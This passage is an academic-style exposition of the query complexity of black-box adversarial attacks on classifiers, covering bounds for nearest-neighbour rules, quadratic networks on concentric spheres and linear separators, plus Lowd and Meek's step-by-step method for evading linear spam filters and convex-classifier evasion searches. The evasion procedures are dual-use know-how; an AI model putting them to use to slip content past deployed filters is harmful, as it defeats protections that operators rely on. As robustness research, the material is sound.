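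Theorem 1 allows for this, since s is about 1/8, but it gives a bound of only 3 queries. That is much too low for an attacker who must succeed 99% of the time, because she also has to beat most of the other classifiers. We get a better bound by applying the theorem only to the unpredictable runs. She must succeed in almost 99% of these, which takes at least 999 queries. Głuch and Urbanke set aside exceptional runs in the same way when they prove their next general result.

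### From error rates to queries

It is usually difficult to calculate s, because it involves every possible perturbation function. Theorem 4 replaces it with quantities closer to those that engineers measure. Głuch and Urbanke state it for a learning algorithm without randomness of its own, under three assumptions:

1. At every point within ε of the data, the probability over S that the classifier is wrong is at most C · δ.
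2. With probability at least 0.99, the classifier's adversarial risk is at least η.
3. With probability at least 0.99, the classifier's ordinary risk is at most δ.

The query complexity at the standard thresholds is then at least log₂(η / (3Cδ)).

The proof starts with any fixed perturbation function p, which moves each input x to a point p(x) within ε of the data. By the first assumption, p(x) lies in the error set with probability at most Cδ. Averaged over all inputs, the expected share that p moves into the error set is therefore at most Cδ. If Cδ is 0.01, for instance, a blind attack moves at most 1% of inputs there on average.

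To succeed against a classifier whose adversarial risk is at least η, the attack has to move at least η/2 of the inputs. Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen: a non-negative quantity with average a reaches a level t with probability at most a/t. The blind attack therefore succeeds with probability at most

Cδ / (η/2) = 2Cδ/η.

Substituting this for s in Theorem 1 gives approximately log₂(η/(2Cδ)). The 3 in the final formula allows for the few training runs in which the second or third assumption fails.

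The bound holds without the third assumption, because the first two are enough for a version of the proof that sets aside only the runs with low adversarial risk. The third assumption connects δ to the classifier's error rate, so the result can be read as a statement about accuracy.

With η = 0.5 and C = 1, the theorem guarantees the following numbers of queries:

| Error rate δ | log₂(η/(3Cδ)) | Queries guaranteed |
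|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.06 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 7.38 | 8 |
| 10^−6 | 17.35 | 18 |
| 10^−20 | 63.85 | 64 |

The last error rate is an estimate that Głuch and Urbanke cite for a network trained on a synthetic task. At a more ordinary error rate, such as the 4.7% of the ResNet-18 networks described earlier, the theorem with C = 1 guarantees only 2 queries, or 3 if attackers with full knowledge could make the classifier mislabel every input. Guaranteeing a thousand queries would require an error rate of about 10^−302.

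### The assumption about nearby points

Setting C = 1 is generous, because the first assumption has to hold at every point within ε of the data, including points that no accuracy test covers. Suppose every training run on the sheet of paper leaves a single dip, one unit wide, somewhere along the ten units of the empty strip. A point in the strip just above the circles then has roughly a 10% chance of lying in the dip, so Cδ must be at least about 0.1 however accurate the classifier is on the data. The adversarial risk was about 1%, and log₂(0.01/0.3) is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This is the correct result, because moving every circle straight up already does well enough without queries.

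Read literally, the assumption also fails if there is even one input that nearly every training run gets wrong, such as a badly smudged digit. The proof can tolerate a few of these, because it uses the bound Cδ only after averaging over inputs. Let a be the largest share of inputs that any blind attack moves into the error set on average over training runs. The same steps then give

QC ≥ log₂(η / (3a)).

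This version slightly extends the published theorem. It compares the damage an attacker can do with full knowledge to the damage an attacker can do with no queries. If an attack with no queries does a third of the full-knowledge damage on average, the lower bound on the number of queries is zero.

To test the guarantee experimentally, an attacker can train her own classifiers, build a perturbation function from them and measure how well it works on freshly trained targets. The damage it does is a lower bound on a, so an effective attack reduces the guarantee the theorem can offer. An ineffective one doesn't confirm the guarantee, because a better blind attack may exist. Estimating s can't easily confirm the larger guarantees either. For 64 queries, s would have to be around 10^−19, far too small to estimate by retraining a classifier.

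### Accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that there is a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to perturbations in a fairly simple setting, and connected it to similar observations in more complex ones. Głuch and Urbanke present Theorem 4 as an answer to that paper. They argue that the tension disappears for a rich class of learning algorithms if the attacker has a limited number of queries, because their security guarantee grows with accuracy.

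Researchers still disagree about how general the original conflict between accuracy and robustness is. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification with neural networks. Images close enough together to force a choice between accuracy and robustness may exist, but they are too rare to appear in the test sets that the paper examined. In practice, however, robust models are still less accurate. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, reports that the most recent robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes.

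Theorem 4 doesn't settle this dispute, because it uses a different notion of robustness. Tsipras and colleagues asked whether damaging perturbations exist. Theorem 4 assumes that they do (its second assumption) and limits how quickly an attacker can find them. For tasks where no accurate classifier can withstand an attacker with full knowledge, a limit on queries may be the only protection available, and Głuch and Urbanke reasonably offer their approach as a way around that difficulty.

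But higher accuracy increases the guarantee only if errors also become rarer in the space around the data. If better training halves the error rate on the data and leaves the error rate nearby unchanged, C doubles and the guarantee stays the same. On some tasks, a single known shift of the inputs might defeat every accurate classifier. The conflict between accuracy and robustness would then be as severe as possible, and hiding the training sample would not reduce it. A rising lower bound also does not prove that the query complexity rises, because the bound can be far below the query complexity, as in the second spot example.

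The guarantee also grows with η, so for a given Cδ, a classifier that an all-knowing attacker can damage more has a higher guaranteed query complexity. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 1% and an adversarial risk of 50%, and another, trained to resist perturbations, has an error rate of 5% and an adversarial risk of 10%. With C = 1, Theorem 4 guarantees 5 queries for the first and none for the second. Yet an attacker who reaches half the optimum against the first makes it mislabel 25% of inputs, while no attacker can exceed 10% against the second. The second classifier is therefore the safer choice, unless the defender can limit attackers to four queries or cares more about the four percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

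## Three learners analysed: nearest neighbour, quadratic network and linear separator

To get a number from the general lower bound, one must first work out how often an attack chosen without queries would succeed against a particular learning algorithm. Głuch and Urbanke do this for the nearest-neighbour rule on a two-dimensional task and for a quadratic network, a simplified stand-in for a small neural network, on a high-dimensional one. They discuss linear separators more briefly and prove no theorem about them.

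### Gaps between training examples

The nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN) stores the training sample and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. Its labels around any point depend on a few nearby examples, so a query in one place reveals almost nothing about the boundary far away.

Inputs are spread evenly over two parallel line segments, each of length m, a distance z apart. The true label is −1 on the lower segment and +1 on the upper one. The training sample has 2m examples, about one per unit of length on each segment. The attacker may move an input by up to ε = z/10.

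Errors come from unusually long gaps between neighbouring examples. Suppose two neighbours on the upper segment are a distance l apart, and consider a point under the gap at height y above the lower segment. If the lower examples are closely spaced, the nearest one is about y away, and 1-NN gives the point the lower label whenever both upper neighbours are farther away than that. The points exactly as far from the lower segment as from an upper example at horizontal position x₀ form a parabola:

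y = z/2 + (x − x₀)² / (2z).

The region with the lower label therefore bulges up into the gap, with a parabola on each side, and peaks in the middle at height z/2 + l²/(8z).

Suppose z = 3, so that ε = 0.3. In a gap of length 5.5, the bulge peaks at height 2.76. This is 0.24 below the upper segment, which is less than ε, so the attacker can push inputs near the middle of the gap into the bulge. In a gap shorter than (4/√5)z ≈ 1.79z, or 5.37, the attacker cannot reach the peak. In a gap longer than 2z, or 6, the bulge crosses the upper segment, and 1-NN mislabels some of the data without any attack. If the examples fall at random with an average gap of 1, a gap exceeds length l with probability e^(−l), so about one gap in 214 is long enough to attack.

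### A lower bound proportional to the sample size

Theorem 2 says that there is a function λ(z), with values between 0 and 1, such that for every z above some constant

QC(1-NN, T(z), 2m, z/10, 1 − λ(z), 0.1) ≥ c · m.

Here T(z) is the two-segment task, and the constant c may depend on z but not on m. To achieve a share 1 − λ(z) of the white-box optimum against 90% of training samples, an attacker needs a number of queries that grows at least linearly with the sample size.

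For the proof, Głuch and Urbanke let the sample size vary slightly. Examples appear at random along each segment at an average rate of one per unit length, which makes the gap lengths independent. They then compare an attacker who chooses her rule without knowing the sample with one who knows it.

A blind rule doesn't depend on where the long gaps are, so it cannot target them. The proof shows that it moves at most about e^(−1.79z) of the inputs into the error set on average. Each segment has about m independent gaps, so the total share moved stays close to its average, just as a coin tossed many times rarely comes up heads 60% of the time. The chance that a blind rule exceeds its average by any fixed percentage shrinks exponentially as m grows. Because the position of each gap depends on where the previous one ended, the proof sorts the gaps into interleaved groups whose members are far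 apart.

An attacker who knows the sample does better by a fixed percentage, because she can push inputs diagonally towards the peak of each bulge. In the gap of length 5.5, she can move a stretch of the segment 0.36 long into the error set, compared with 0.13 for a push straight down. The total length she moves also stays close to its average, so a blind rule reaches a share 1 − λ(z) of it only with probability exponentially small in m. Theorem 1 takes the logarithm of that probability, which gives a bound proportional to m.

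The true query complexity at this share can't grow much faster than the bound, because an attacker can find the long gaps by querying a fine grid of points along both segments, whose size also grows in proportion to m.

### What the nearest-neighbour bound leaves open

The proof relies on an informed attacker beating a blind one by a fixed percentage, so Theorem 2 covers only attackers who aim for nearly the whole white-box optimum. The paper doesn't work out how much an attacker can achieve without queries, but this is easy to calculate.

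Suppose the attacker moves every upper input down by z/10 and every lower input up by z/10. An upper input then sits at height 0.9z, at least 0.9z from every lower example. It keeps its correct label if there is an upper example within a horizontal distance of √(0.9² − 0.1²) · z ≈ 0.894z on either side. The move can therefore succeed only if the window of length 1.79z centred on the input contains no upper example, which has probability e^(−1.79z). The same holds for lower inputs, so the attack succeeds on at most about e^(−1.79z) of all inputs, which is about 0.47% for z = 3. Allowing for the random positions of the examples on the opposite segment lowers this to about 0.41%.

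Apart from small effects at the ends, neither this share nor the optimum depends on m, because longer segments only add more gaps of the same kind. For z = 3, the white-box optimum, found by adding up the stretch that an informed attacker can reach in each gap, is at most about 0.57%. The attack without queries therefore reaches at least 70% of the optimum for any large m. At α = 1/2 and z = 3, the query complexity of 1-NN is thus 0 for any large sample, and the bound proportional to m can apply only to the remaining 30% or less.

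For larger z, the blind attack falls further behind the informed one, but there is also much less to attack. At z = 10, the blind attack succeeds on fewer than two inputs in 100 million, and each segment needs about 60 million examples before we can expect one gap long enough to attack. With the constants in the published proof, the inequality that separates the two attackers holds only when z is about 30 or more, where the blind attack's success rate is below 10^−23. A tighter proof would probably cover smaller z, since aiming at the peaks helps at any distance. Even so, Theorem 2 is better evidence of how the query complexity grows with m than of how safe a particular 1-NN classifier is.

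Głuch and Urbanke present the result as a property of K-NN algorithms, which take a vote among the K nearest examples, but their theorem covers only K = 1 in two dimensions. They conjecture that something similar happens in higher dimensions. They also cite experiments in which K-NN classifiers were hard to attack without inside knowledge, which are discussed in the later section on experiments without queries.

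### Concentric spheres

For the quadratic network, keeping the training sample secret hides the orientation of the errors rather than a long list of local gaps. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task so that both the data and the decision boundary could be described exactly. Each input has d coordinates and is equally likely to lie on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both centred at the origin. The label identifies the sphere, and the true boundary is the sphere of radius 1.15 halfway between the two.

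The quadratic network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and squares it. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a learned number and adds another. Gilmer and colleagues show that its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid centred on the origin:

a₁u₁² + a₂u₂² + … + a_d u_d² = 1,

where u₁, …, u_d are the input's coordinates along the axes of the ellipsoid. The network labels every input correctly exactly when all the coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.592 and 1. A coefficient above 1 means that the ellipsoid cuts inside the inner sphere along that axis, and one below 0.592 means that it sticks out beyond the outer sphere.

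With d = 500 and 1,000 hidden units, the network learned a perfect boundary when every training step used fresh data, so it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it repeatedly on a fixed sample of a million points, most of the coefficients were outside the permitted range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The effects of wrong coefficients on different axes almost always cancel out for a random input, but an attacker can search for the rare inputs where they don't.

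No test could measure such a low error rate directly, so Gilmer and colleagues estimated it from the coefficients with a normal approximation. Different parts of their paper give 10^−11 and 10^−20 for quadratic networks, and they caution that the approximation may be inaccurate this far out in the tail. Głuch and Urbanke cite 10^−20, together with an adversarial risk of about 1/2 at ε ≈ 0.18. In Gilmer and colleagues' paper, however, 0.18 is the average distance to the nearest error for a different network, which has two hidden layers and was trained on 50 million points. For both networks, errors were too rare to show up in random testing, but gradient searches or the coefficients revealed them.

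Rare errors can lie close to most inputs on a high-dimensional sphere because nearly all of the sphere's area is close to its equator, whichever direction we choose as north. A cap is the region around a pole above some height. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the unit sphere begins only 0.104 above the equator, so a push of that size can bring half the sphere into it. Among error sets of a given size, a cap is the farthest from the other points on average. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that any classifier with a constant error rate has errors within a distance of order 1/√d of a typical input.

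Classifiers may have more room to move their errors away from typical inputs on real data than on spheres. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covered 1% of the images and was on average 6.59 away from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and notes that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. The same caution applies to using a query bound for spheres on real images.

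### Replacing the network's errors with a cap

The network's true error set is the region between a ball and an ellipsoid, which is awkward to analyse. Głuch and Urbanke replace it with a single cap, slightly thickened so that it has volume. A coin toss decides which sphere the cap is on, and the cap covers 1% of that sphere and points in a uniformly random direction. They justify the random direction by arguing that the data look the same from every direction, so any reasonable training procedure should be equally likely to leave its errors in any orientation.

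If ε equals the height at which the cap begins, an attacker who knows the cap's direction can move half of the affected sphere into the cap. An attacker who doesn't know the direction will struggle to guess it, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Lemma 1 turns this into a lower bound. A rule fixed in advance that does nearly the maximum damage to a cap in direction v can't do the same to a cap whose direction is between 88.2° and 91.8° from v. A fixed proportion of points can reach either cap within ε but not their overlap, and the rule sends each of these points to a single location, which lies in at most one cap. The rule can therefore be close to optimal only against directions outside this band, and these make up a share of all directions that shrinks exponentially with d. By Theorem 1, an attacker needs a number of queries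 at least proportional to d to achieve at least 1 − λ of the optimum, for some unspecified constant λ, even if she needs to succeed only a third of the time.

A similar argument, which is not in the paper, extends the bound to half the optimum. With a hundred caps in nearly perpendicular directions, a push of length ε has to be divided among the directions, and even the best push brings a typical point into only about ten caps. A rule that reached half the optimum against every cap would have to bring a quarter of the sphere into each, or 25 caps per point on average. No rule can therefore reach half the optimum against all hundred, so again a rule can do so for only an exponentially small share of directions.

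The constant in the bound is small. With the angles in the published proof, the guarantee rises by about one query for every 1,400 dimensions, and at d = 500 it is zero. Głuch and Urbanke did not try to optimise the constant, so the bound describes growth with d but is of little use for estimating the number of queries for a network of this size.

### Finding the cap by averaging

They also give an attack on the cap whose number of queries grows in proportion to d. It works as follows:

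1. Query a number of random points on each sphere, proportional to d.
2. Keep the points that the classifier mislabels.
3. Average them to get a direction.
4. Move every input by ε in that direction, along the surface of its sphere.

Each mislabelled point lies in the cap, so it has a component of at least about 2.3/√d in the cap's direction. Its other components are random and mostly cancel in the average. Averaging k errors leaves noise of length about 1/√k, so the average is roughly aligned with the cap's direction once k is a fixed multiple of d. To reach half the optimum, the angle between the two must be no more than about 45°, which takes roughly d/7 errors, or 72 for d = 500. Since only one query in a hundred on the affected sphere finds an error, the attacker needs about 7,000 queries on each sphere, plus a margin for bad luck.

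In this attack, the attacker chooses all her queries in advance, and the number she needs has the same order of growth as a lower bound that also covers adaptive attackers. Adaptive queries can therefore save at most a constant factor for the cap. With a larger multiple of d queries, the same attack gets as close to the full optimum as she likes when d is large, so the upper and lower bounds also have the same order at the share 1 − λ.

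### From the cap back to the network

The results about the cap are proved, but Głuch and Urbanke only conjecture that an attacker needs no more queries for the cap than for a quadratic network with the same 1% error rate. If they are right, the lower bound for the cap also holds for the network. Their reason is that the cap's distribution has less entropy, but the earlier examples showed that entropy is an unreliable guide to query complexity, so it gives the conjecture only limited support.

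The two error sets also differ in symmetry. An ellipsoid centred on the origin is symmetric, so if the network mislabels a point x, it also mislabels −x. Random errors on opposite sides nearly cancel when averaged, so the averaging attack gives no useful direction. The matching upper bound therefore does not carry over to the network.

Głuch and Urbanke also consider error sets made of several caps, which resemble an ellipsoid more closely. If k caps point in independent directions, an attacker facing a single hidden cap can invent the other k − 1. She knows where the invented caps are, so she can run any attack designed for k caps without extra queries. If the caps have fixed positions relative to one another, she has to simulate them by rotating the hidden cap k times, so each simulated query takes k real ones. The resulting lower bounds on the number of queries are of order d for independent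 caps and d/k for fixed ones, and both depend on another unproved statement, the Cap conjecture. An ellipsoid has d perpendicular axes, and in the run with the estimated error rate of 10^−11, 394 of its 500 coefficients were wrong. With k that close to d, the bound d/k guarantees only a constant number of queries.

In the other direction, they expect that an attack with about d² queries should be possible, since about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid, but they don't construct one. A simple method comes close to that count. The label changes exactly once along any ray from the origin, and a binary search finds the radius where it changes. Each radius gives one linear equation for the d(d + 1)/2 unknown coefficients in the ellipsoid's formula. For d = 500, that is 125,250 searches, or about 2.5 million queries at 20 per search. It remains to show how precisely the attacker must know the ellipsoid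 to do half the possible damage.

For networks with extremely low error rates, Głuch and Urbanke use a different argument, based on Theorem 4. They set ε = 0.1 and assume that points within this distance of the spheres are at most C times as likely to be mislabelled as points on them. With C = 1 and an error rate of 10^−20, their formula guarantees that an attacker needs at least 61 queries. They consider the assumption consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, but for the quadratic network it requires an enormous C. An attacker can move an inner point out to radius 1.1, close to the true boundary. If the average coefficient is at the midpoint of its permitted range, the normal approximation that gives an error rate of 10^−20 on the inner sphere gives about 5% at radius 1.1. With a 5% error rate, the guaranteed minimum falls from 61 queries to 1.

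They also claim that limiting queries allows perturbations of order √d times larger than the best possible defence could tolerate against an unrestricted attacker. This relies on a formula they attribute to their earlier paper, *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), which would limit the tolerable ε to order 1/d at a constant error rate. Their own example of a mislabelled cap contradicts this limit. If the cap covers 1% of the sphere, even an attacker with full knowledge needs perturbations of about 2.3/√d to succeed on half of the sphere. Perturbations of order 1/√d are therefore tolerable in this case even without a query limit, so the claimed √d advantage disappears.

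### Recovering a straight line

A linear separator labels inputs by which side of a straight line they fall on. Suppose a learner receives examples from the two-segment task and returns a line that runs between the segments. The attacker can find this line by running the binary search described earlier twice, once across each end of the strip. With ten queries per search, 20 in total, she can locate both crossing points to within about a thousandth of the distance between the segments.

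She searches at the ends because the error in the line's height between two known points is never larger than at the worse of the two, whereas two searches close together would leave a large error at the far end. The count of 20 depends on the precision she wants but not on m, because more examples determine the line more exactly but still leave only two unknown numbers to find.

The attacker can do well on this task even without the searches. A line that stays between two segments of length m rises or falls by at most z over that length, so when m is large it is almost parallel to them, and the shortest path to it from any input is almost straight across. Moving every input straight across by z/10 therefore does nearly all the possible damage, wherever the line is. The query complexity is thus 0 for any fixed α below 1 once m is large enough. From the 20 queries the attacker learns which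 inputs this rule will work on, but they hardly increase the number of such inputs.

The query complexity also depends on how the learner chooses its line. Głuch and Urbanke point out that a support vector machine, which picks the line with the widest margin on both sides, would return nearly the midline for a large sample. No input could then reach the boundary with a move of z/10, so there would be nothing to attack and the query complexity would be 0. They also suggest that linear classifiers in d dimensions need only polynomially many queries in d, a claim that belongs to the theory of learning boundaries from labels.

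### The three learners compared

| | Nearest neighbour | Quadratic network | Linear separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Two segments in the plane | Concentric spheres in d dimensions | Two segments in the plane |
| What the attacker lacks | Positions of the long gaps | Shape and orientation of the ellipsoid | Two crossing points |
| Proved lower bound | Order m, for nearly the whole optimum and large z | Order d, for a single random cap in place of the network | None |
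| Attack | Straight push: 0 queries, at least 70% of the optimum at z = 3 | Averaging: order d queries, for the cap only | Two searches: about 20 queries to find the line; straight push: 0 queries |
| Unproved | Same behaviour in higher dimensions | That the cap is no harder to attack than the network; an attack with about d² queries | Polynomial growth with d in many dimensions |

On the two-segment task, an attacker who wants almost the whole optimum needs a number of queries proportional to m against nearest neighbour and none against the linear separator. If she wants only half the optimum and z = 3, she needs no queries against either, because the same straight push works against both.

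Learners are harder to compare on the spheres because they need different amounts of data. Nearest neighbour might need about 2^(d log d) examples there, and if a bound proportional to the sample size carried over, its query complexity would be similarly large. The quadratic network learns from far fewer examples and might fall to about d² queries. Głuch and Urbanke also mention a learner that should reach a small adversarial risk from about d⁴ examples, and the number of queries hardly matters once that risk is small. They doubt that the three can be compared directly. With only a million examples in 500 dimensions, nearest neighbour would not classify the spheres accurately, so a defender could not choose it for its high query complexity.

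## What theory says about learning a boundary from labels

On the two-segment task, an attacker could locate the linear separator with about 20 queries, but pushing every input straight across did nearly as much damage without any. Learning the boundary and exploiting it are different tasks, and "learning the boundary" can itself refer to at least four goals:

| Goal | What the attacker has to produce |
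|---|---|
| Boundary point | A point close to one given input that the classifier labels differently |
| Working attack | A perturbation function that achieves a set share of the white-box optimum |
| Approximate extraction | A copy that agrees with the classifier on nearly all inputs drawn from D |
| Exact extraction | A copy that agrees with the classifier at every point in the space |

An attacker with an exact copy has white-box access, so she can reach the other three goals if she has enough computing time, but an approximate copy may be useless to her.

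### Agreement without an attack

Suppose a classifier f labels 99% of inputs correctly. The attacker already knows the true labelling h, so she can use h as her copy of f. It needs no queries and agrees with f on 99% of inputs, but it disagrees with f at every point where f errs. Searching h therefore reveals none of the errors she could push inputs into. In the sheet-of-paper example, f errs only in the empty strip, so h agrees with f on 100% of inputs and is still useless for finding errors.

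A working attack doesn't require an exact copy either. In the earlier example with 1,000 cells, the attacker reached the white-box optimum without knowing which spots the classifier mislabelled.

### Binary search

An attacker can find a boundary point by binary search between two points with different labels. Reducing an interval of length G to length η takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) also uses a version for relative precision, which queries the geometric mean of the distances to the interval's two ends instead of the midpoint. If the boundary lies between 1 and 1,024 units away along a line, the attacker needs 17 queries to find its distance to within 0.01 units, but 10 to find it to within 1%.

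The search finds a crossing on the line she chose, but the nearest crossing may be much closer. With many coordinates, she can't try every direction, so she needs to know something about the boundary's shape to choose her lines.

### Linear classifiers

In d dimensions, a linear classifier's boundary is the set of points where w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d = T. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold T by the same nonzero number leaves the boundary unchanged, so d boundary points in general position are enough to determine it. If the search for each boundary point takes ten queries, as in the plane, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries for d = 100, plus a few to find starting points. Boundary points that lie close together can again leave large errors in the estimated boundary elsewhere.

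Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, avoid this by searching along one feature at a time. Their attacker is a spammer who wants to get a message past a linear filter as cheaply as possible, where each feature has its own cost per unit of change. Her attack has four steps:

1. Start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Change the features of the blocked message one by one to match the other until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight, which becomes the unit of measurement.
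2. Search along this feature for a point almost on the boundary, then step one unit away from the boundary.
3. From there, move along each of the other features in turn until the label changes. If the change comes after a distance t, that feature's weight is 1/t.
4. Return to the original message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

The resulting change is at most slightly larger than the smallest possible one. Although the attacker wanted only one boundary point, she also approximately learned every weight large enough to matter while finding it.

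She can't search this way if features are only present or absent, like words in an e-mail. For example, a filter with 20 word features might block every message containing more than ten of the words, plus one secret combination of exactly ten. A linear classifier can do this by giving the ten secret words a weight of 1.01 and the others 0.99, with a threshold of 10.09. There are 184,756 combinations of ten words, and only messages with exactly ten of the words can help identify the secret one, so exact extraction can take 184,755 queries. Yet the rule "block more than ten" agrees with the filter on all but one of the 1,048,576 possible messages.

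Lowd and Meek show that the attacker can still find a small change that works if all word changes count equally. She starts from a message that passes and lists its differences from the one she wants to send. She then undoes differences, or replaces two with one, as long as the message still passes. When no such step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of differences needed to pass.

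They simulated this attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker came within 17% of the minimum, and in none did she exceed it by more than 50%. With a vocabulary of 23,000 words, the median number of queries was 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. With 1,000 words, the median was between 9,000 and 25,000. Between 16% and 28% of runs failed at the start because swapping words in the message body never changed the label.

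### Classifiers with one convex class

A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Nelson and colleagues study classifiers for which at least one of the two classes is convex. These include linear classifiers and the quadratic network from the previous section, whose boundary is an ellipsoid.

Suppose the blocked class is convex, and the attacker measures a change by adding up the absolute changes to all D features (the ℓ1 norm). The points within distance C of her message form a diamond-shaped region with 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature by C. If the filter blocks every corner, it must also block everything between them, so no change of size C can work. If it passes a corner, she has a change that works. Multi-line search tests the corners and adjusts C by binary search. With D = 100 and ten rounds, it takes at most about 2,000 queries,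 or 1,000 for a linear classifier, where half the corners can be ruled out in advance.

A refined version searches one direction for several steps before testing the others, so the number of queries grows as √L · D instead of L · D, where L is the number of rounds. No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, which is 100 in this example. The proof in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) constructs two classifiers that give identical replies to any smaller set of queries but have no near-optimal evasion in common.

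The number of queries needed to extract a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with D. Nelson and colleagues thus show that an attacker can quickly find small changes that evade classifiers she couldn't extract. She needs only one point that works against every classifier consistent with the replies so far, however much those classifiers differ elsewhere.

Her success depends on how she measures distance. If the corners are at distance 1, the largest ball that fits inside the diamond has a radius of 1/√D. With D = 100, if the filter blocks all the corners, she can rule out only changes with a straight-line length below 0.1. She can search in more directions, but the number she needs for straight-line distance can grow exponentially with D. For the case where the passing class is convex instead, Nelson and colleagues give a randomised method for the ℓ1 norm that takes on the order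 of D⁵ queries, or roughly ten billion for D = 100.

These counts are for a single input. The q-bounded adversary must produce a rule for all inputs, so she would need to generalise from the points she finds. The extracted weights of a linear classifier let her do this, but for a general convex class she may have to search again for each input.

### Membership and equivalence queries

Learning theorists call a label query a membership query because it reveals whether a point belongs to a class. Dana Angluin's 1988 work on learning from queries also covered equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete classifier and receives confirmation or a counterexample.

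Some rules are easy to learn from membership queries alone. Suppose a filter blocks a message only if certain words are present and certain others absent. Starting from a blocked message, the attacker changes each of the n features, one at a time. The label changes exactly when the feature is part of the rule, so n queries reveal the whole rule. But Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes only two messages. An attacker who knows one of them may have to try exponentially many messages to find the other, even if it is much closer to the one she wants to send.

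An equivalence query would be very useful to an attacker, because if she proposed the true labelling h, any counterexample would be a point in the error set. In the earlier example with 2^20 spots, one equivalence query would find the mislabelled spot, while membership queries take more than a million. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this advantage depends on which proposals are allowed. If the learner may propose only classifiers that mark exactly one of n points, unhelpful counterexamples can force her to make n − 1 proposals.

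Deployed classifiers don't answer equivalence queries, but an attacker can approximate one by comparing her copy with the classifier on random inputs. If the two agree on 299 inputs in a row, she can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of the distribution. This is a good test of approximate extraction, but it will almost never find errors away from the data.

### Queries and computing time

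An attacker who knows every weight of a linear classifier may still be unable to work out whether a given feature can ever change the label, and further queries would not help her. Lowd and Meek prove that this problem is NP-complete when each feature is either present or absent, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given total. The numbers become the weights and the total becomes the threshold, so an extra feature with a tiny weight can change the label only if some of the numbers add up exactly to the total.

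Cryptography provides a similar obstacle to learning neural networks from labels. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit. Without the key, no feasible computation can tell its outputs from coin tosses, even on inputs the attacker chooses. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist, and a neural network can compute one because a few units can imitate any logic gate.

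Suppose a network computes a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key. After 150 queries, the chance that any wrong key fits all the replies is about one in four million. An attacker with unlimited computing time could therefore extract the network exactly, but one with realistic resources couldn't predict the next label noticeably better than by guessing. If pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient algorithm can extract every neural network from label queries. Efficient extraction may still be possible for networks produced by ordinary training, and researchers have tested this experimentally.

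### Certifying a classifier by query

A certifier is an outside party who wants to measure a classifier's robustness without seeing inside it. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner give the certifier random inputs and label queries. The certifier must estimate the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels or that an allowed perturbation could move across the decision boundary. The number of queries may depend on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the classifier or data distribution.

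Under the ℓ1 norm, the permitted moves from an input in the plane fill a diamond, and any straight-line boundary that cuts the diamond separates at least one corner from the input. The certifier therefore needs to query only the input and the four corners. By a standard bound on sampling error, 738 random inputs, or 3,690 queries, are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

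The input and the four corners form a witness set, meaning that their labels determine whether a permitted move can cross the boundary, whichever classifier in the class is being tested. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner prove that a finite witness set exists whenever classifiers in the class can cut into the region of permitted moves in only finitely many minimal ways. A diamond meets this condition because it has one minimal cut for each corner, but a disc does not, because it has one for every point on its circumference.

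Under straight-line distance, the permitted moves fill a disc, and certification becomes impossible because of the same thin slivers that prevent a perfect adversary from succeeding. If the distribution always produces the same point, the correct answer is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the line cuts the disc around that point. When the line cuts off a sliver that contains none of the queries, the correct answer changes but the replies stay the same.

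Certification becomes possible again if the certifier may give either answer when the boundary is just outside the disc. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and the certifier may count an input as vulnerable if the boundary is within distance 1 + γ. It can then query the corners of a regular polygon that contains the disc and lies within radius 1 + γ. Any line that cuts the disc separates at least one corner from the input. Every corner is within distance 1 + γ of the input, so any line that separates a corner from the input is also within that distance. A tolerance γ of 10% requires eight corners per input, and a tolerance of 1% requires 23.

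Tolerance doesn't help with every class. One example is the class of classifiers that label exactly one point in the plane positive. Its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible combination, is 1, so it is easy to learn from random examples. But after any finite number of queries, the positive point could still be inside the disc or far outside it, so no certifier can succeed. If the data is spread smoothly over the plane, a copy that labels everything negative achieves approximate extraction without any queries, but no number of queries guarantees finding the one point where the copy is wrong.

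### From efficient attackers to robust learning

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner also show how a learner can use an attacker's method to train a robust classifier. They assume that some classifier in the class is correct on every input and every point within reach of it. They assume too that the adversary is perfect, queries only points within reach of her inputs, and needs a fixed number of queries per input.

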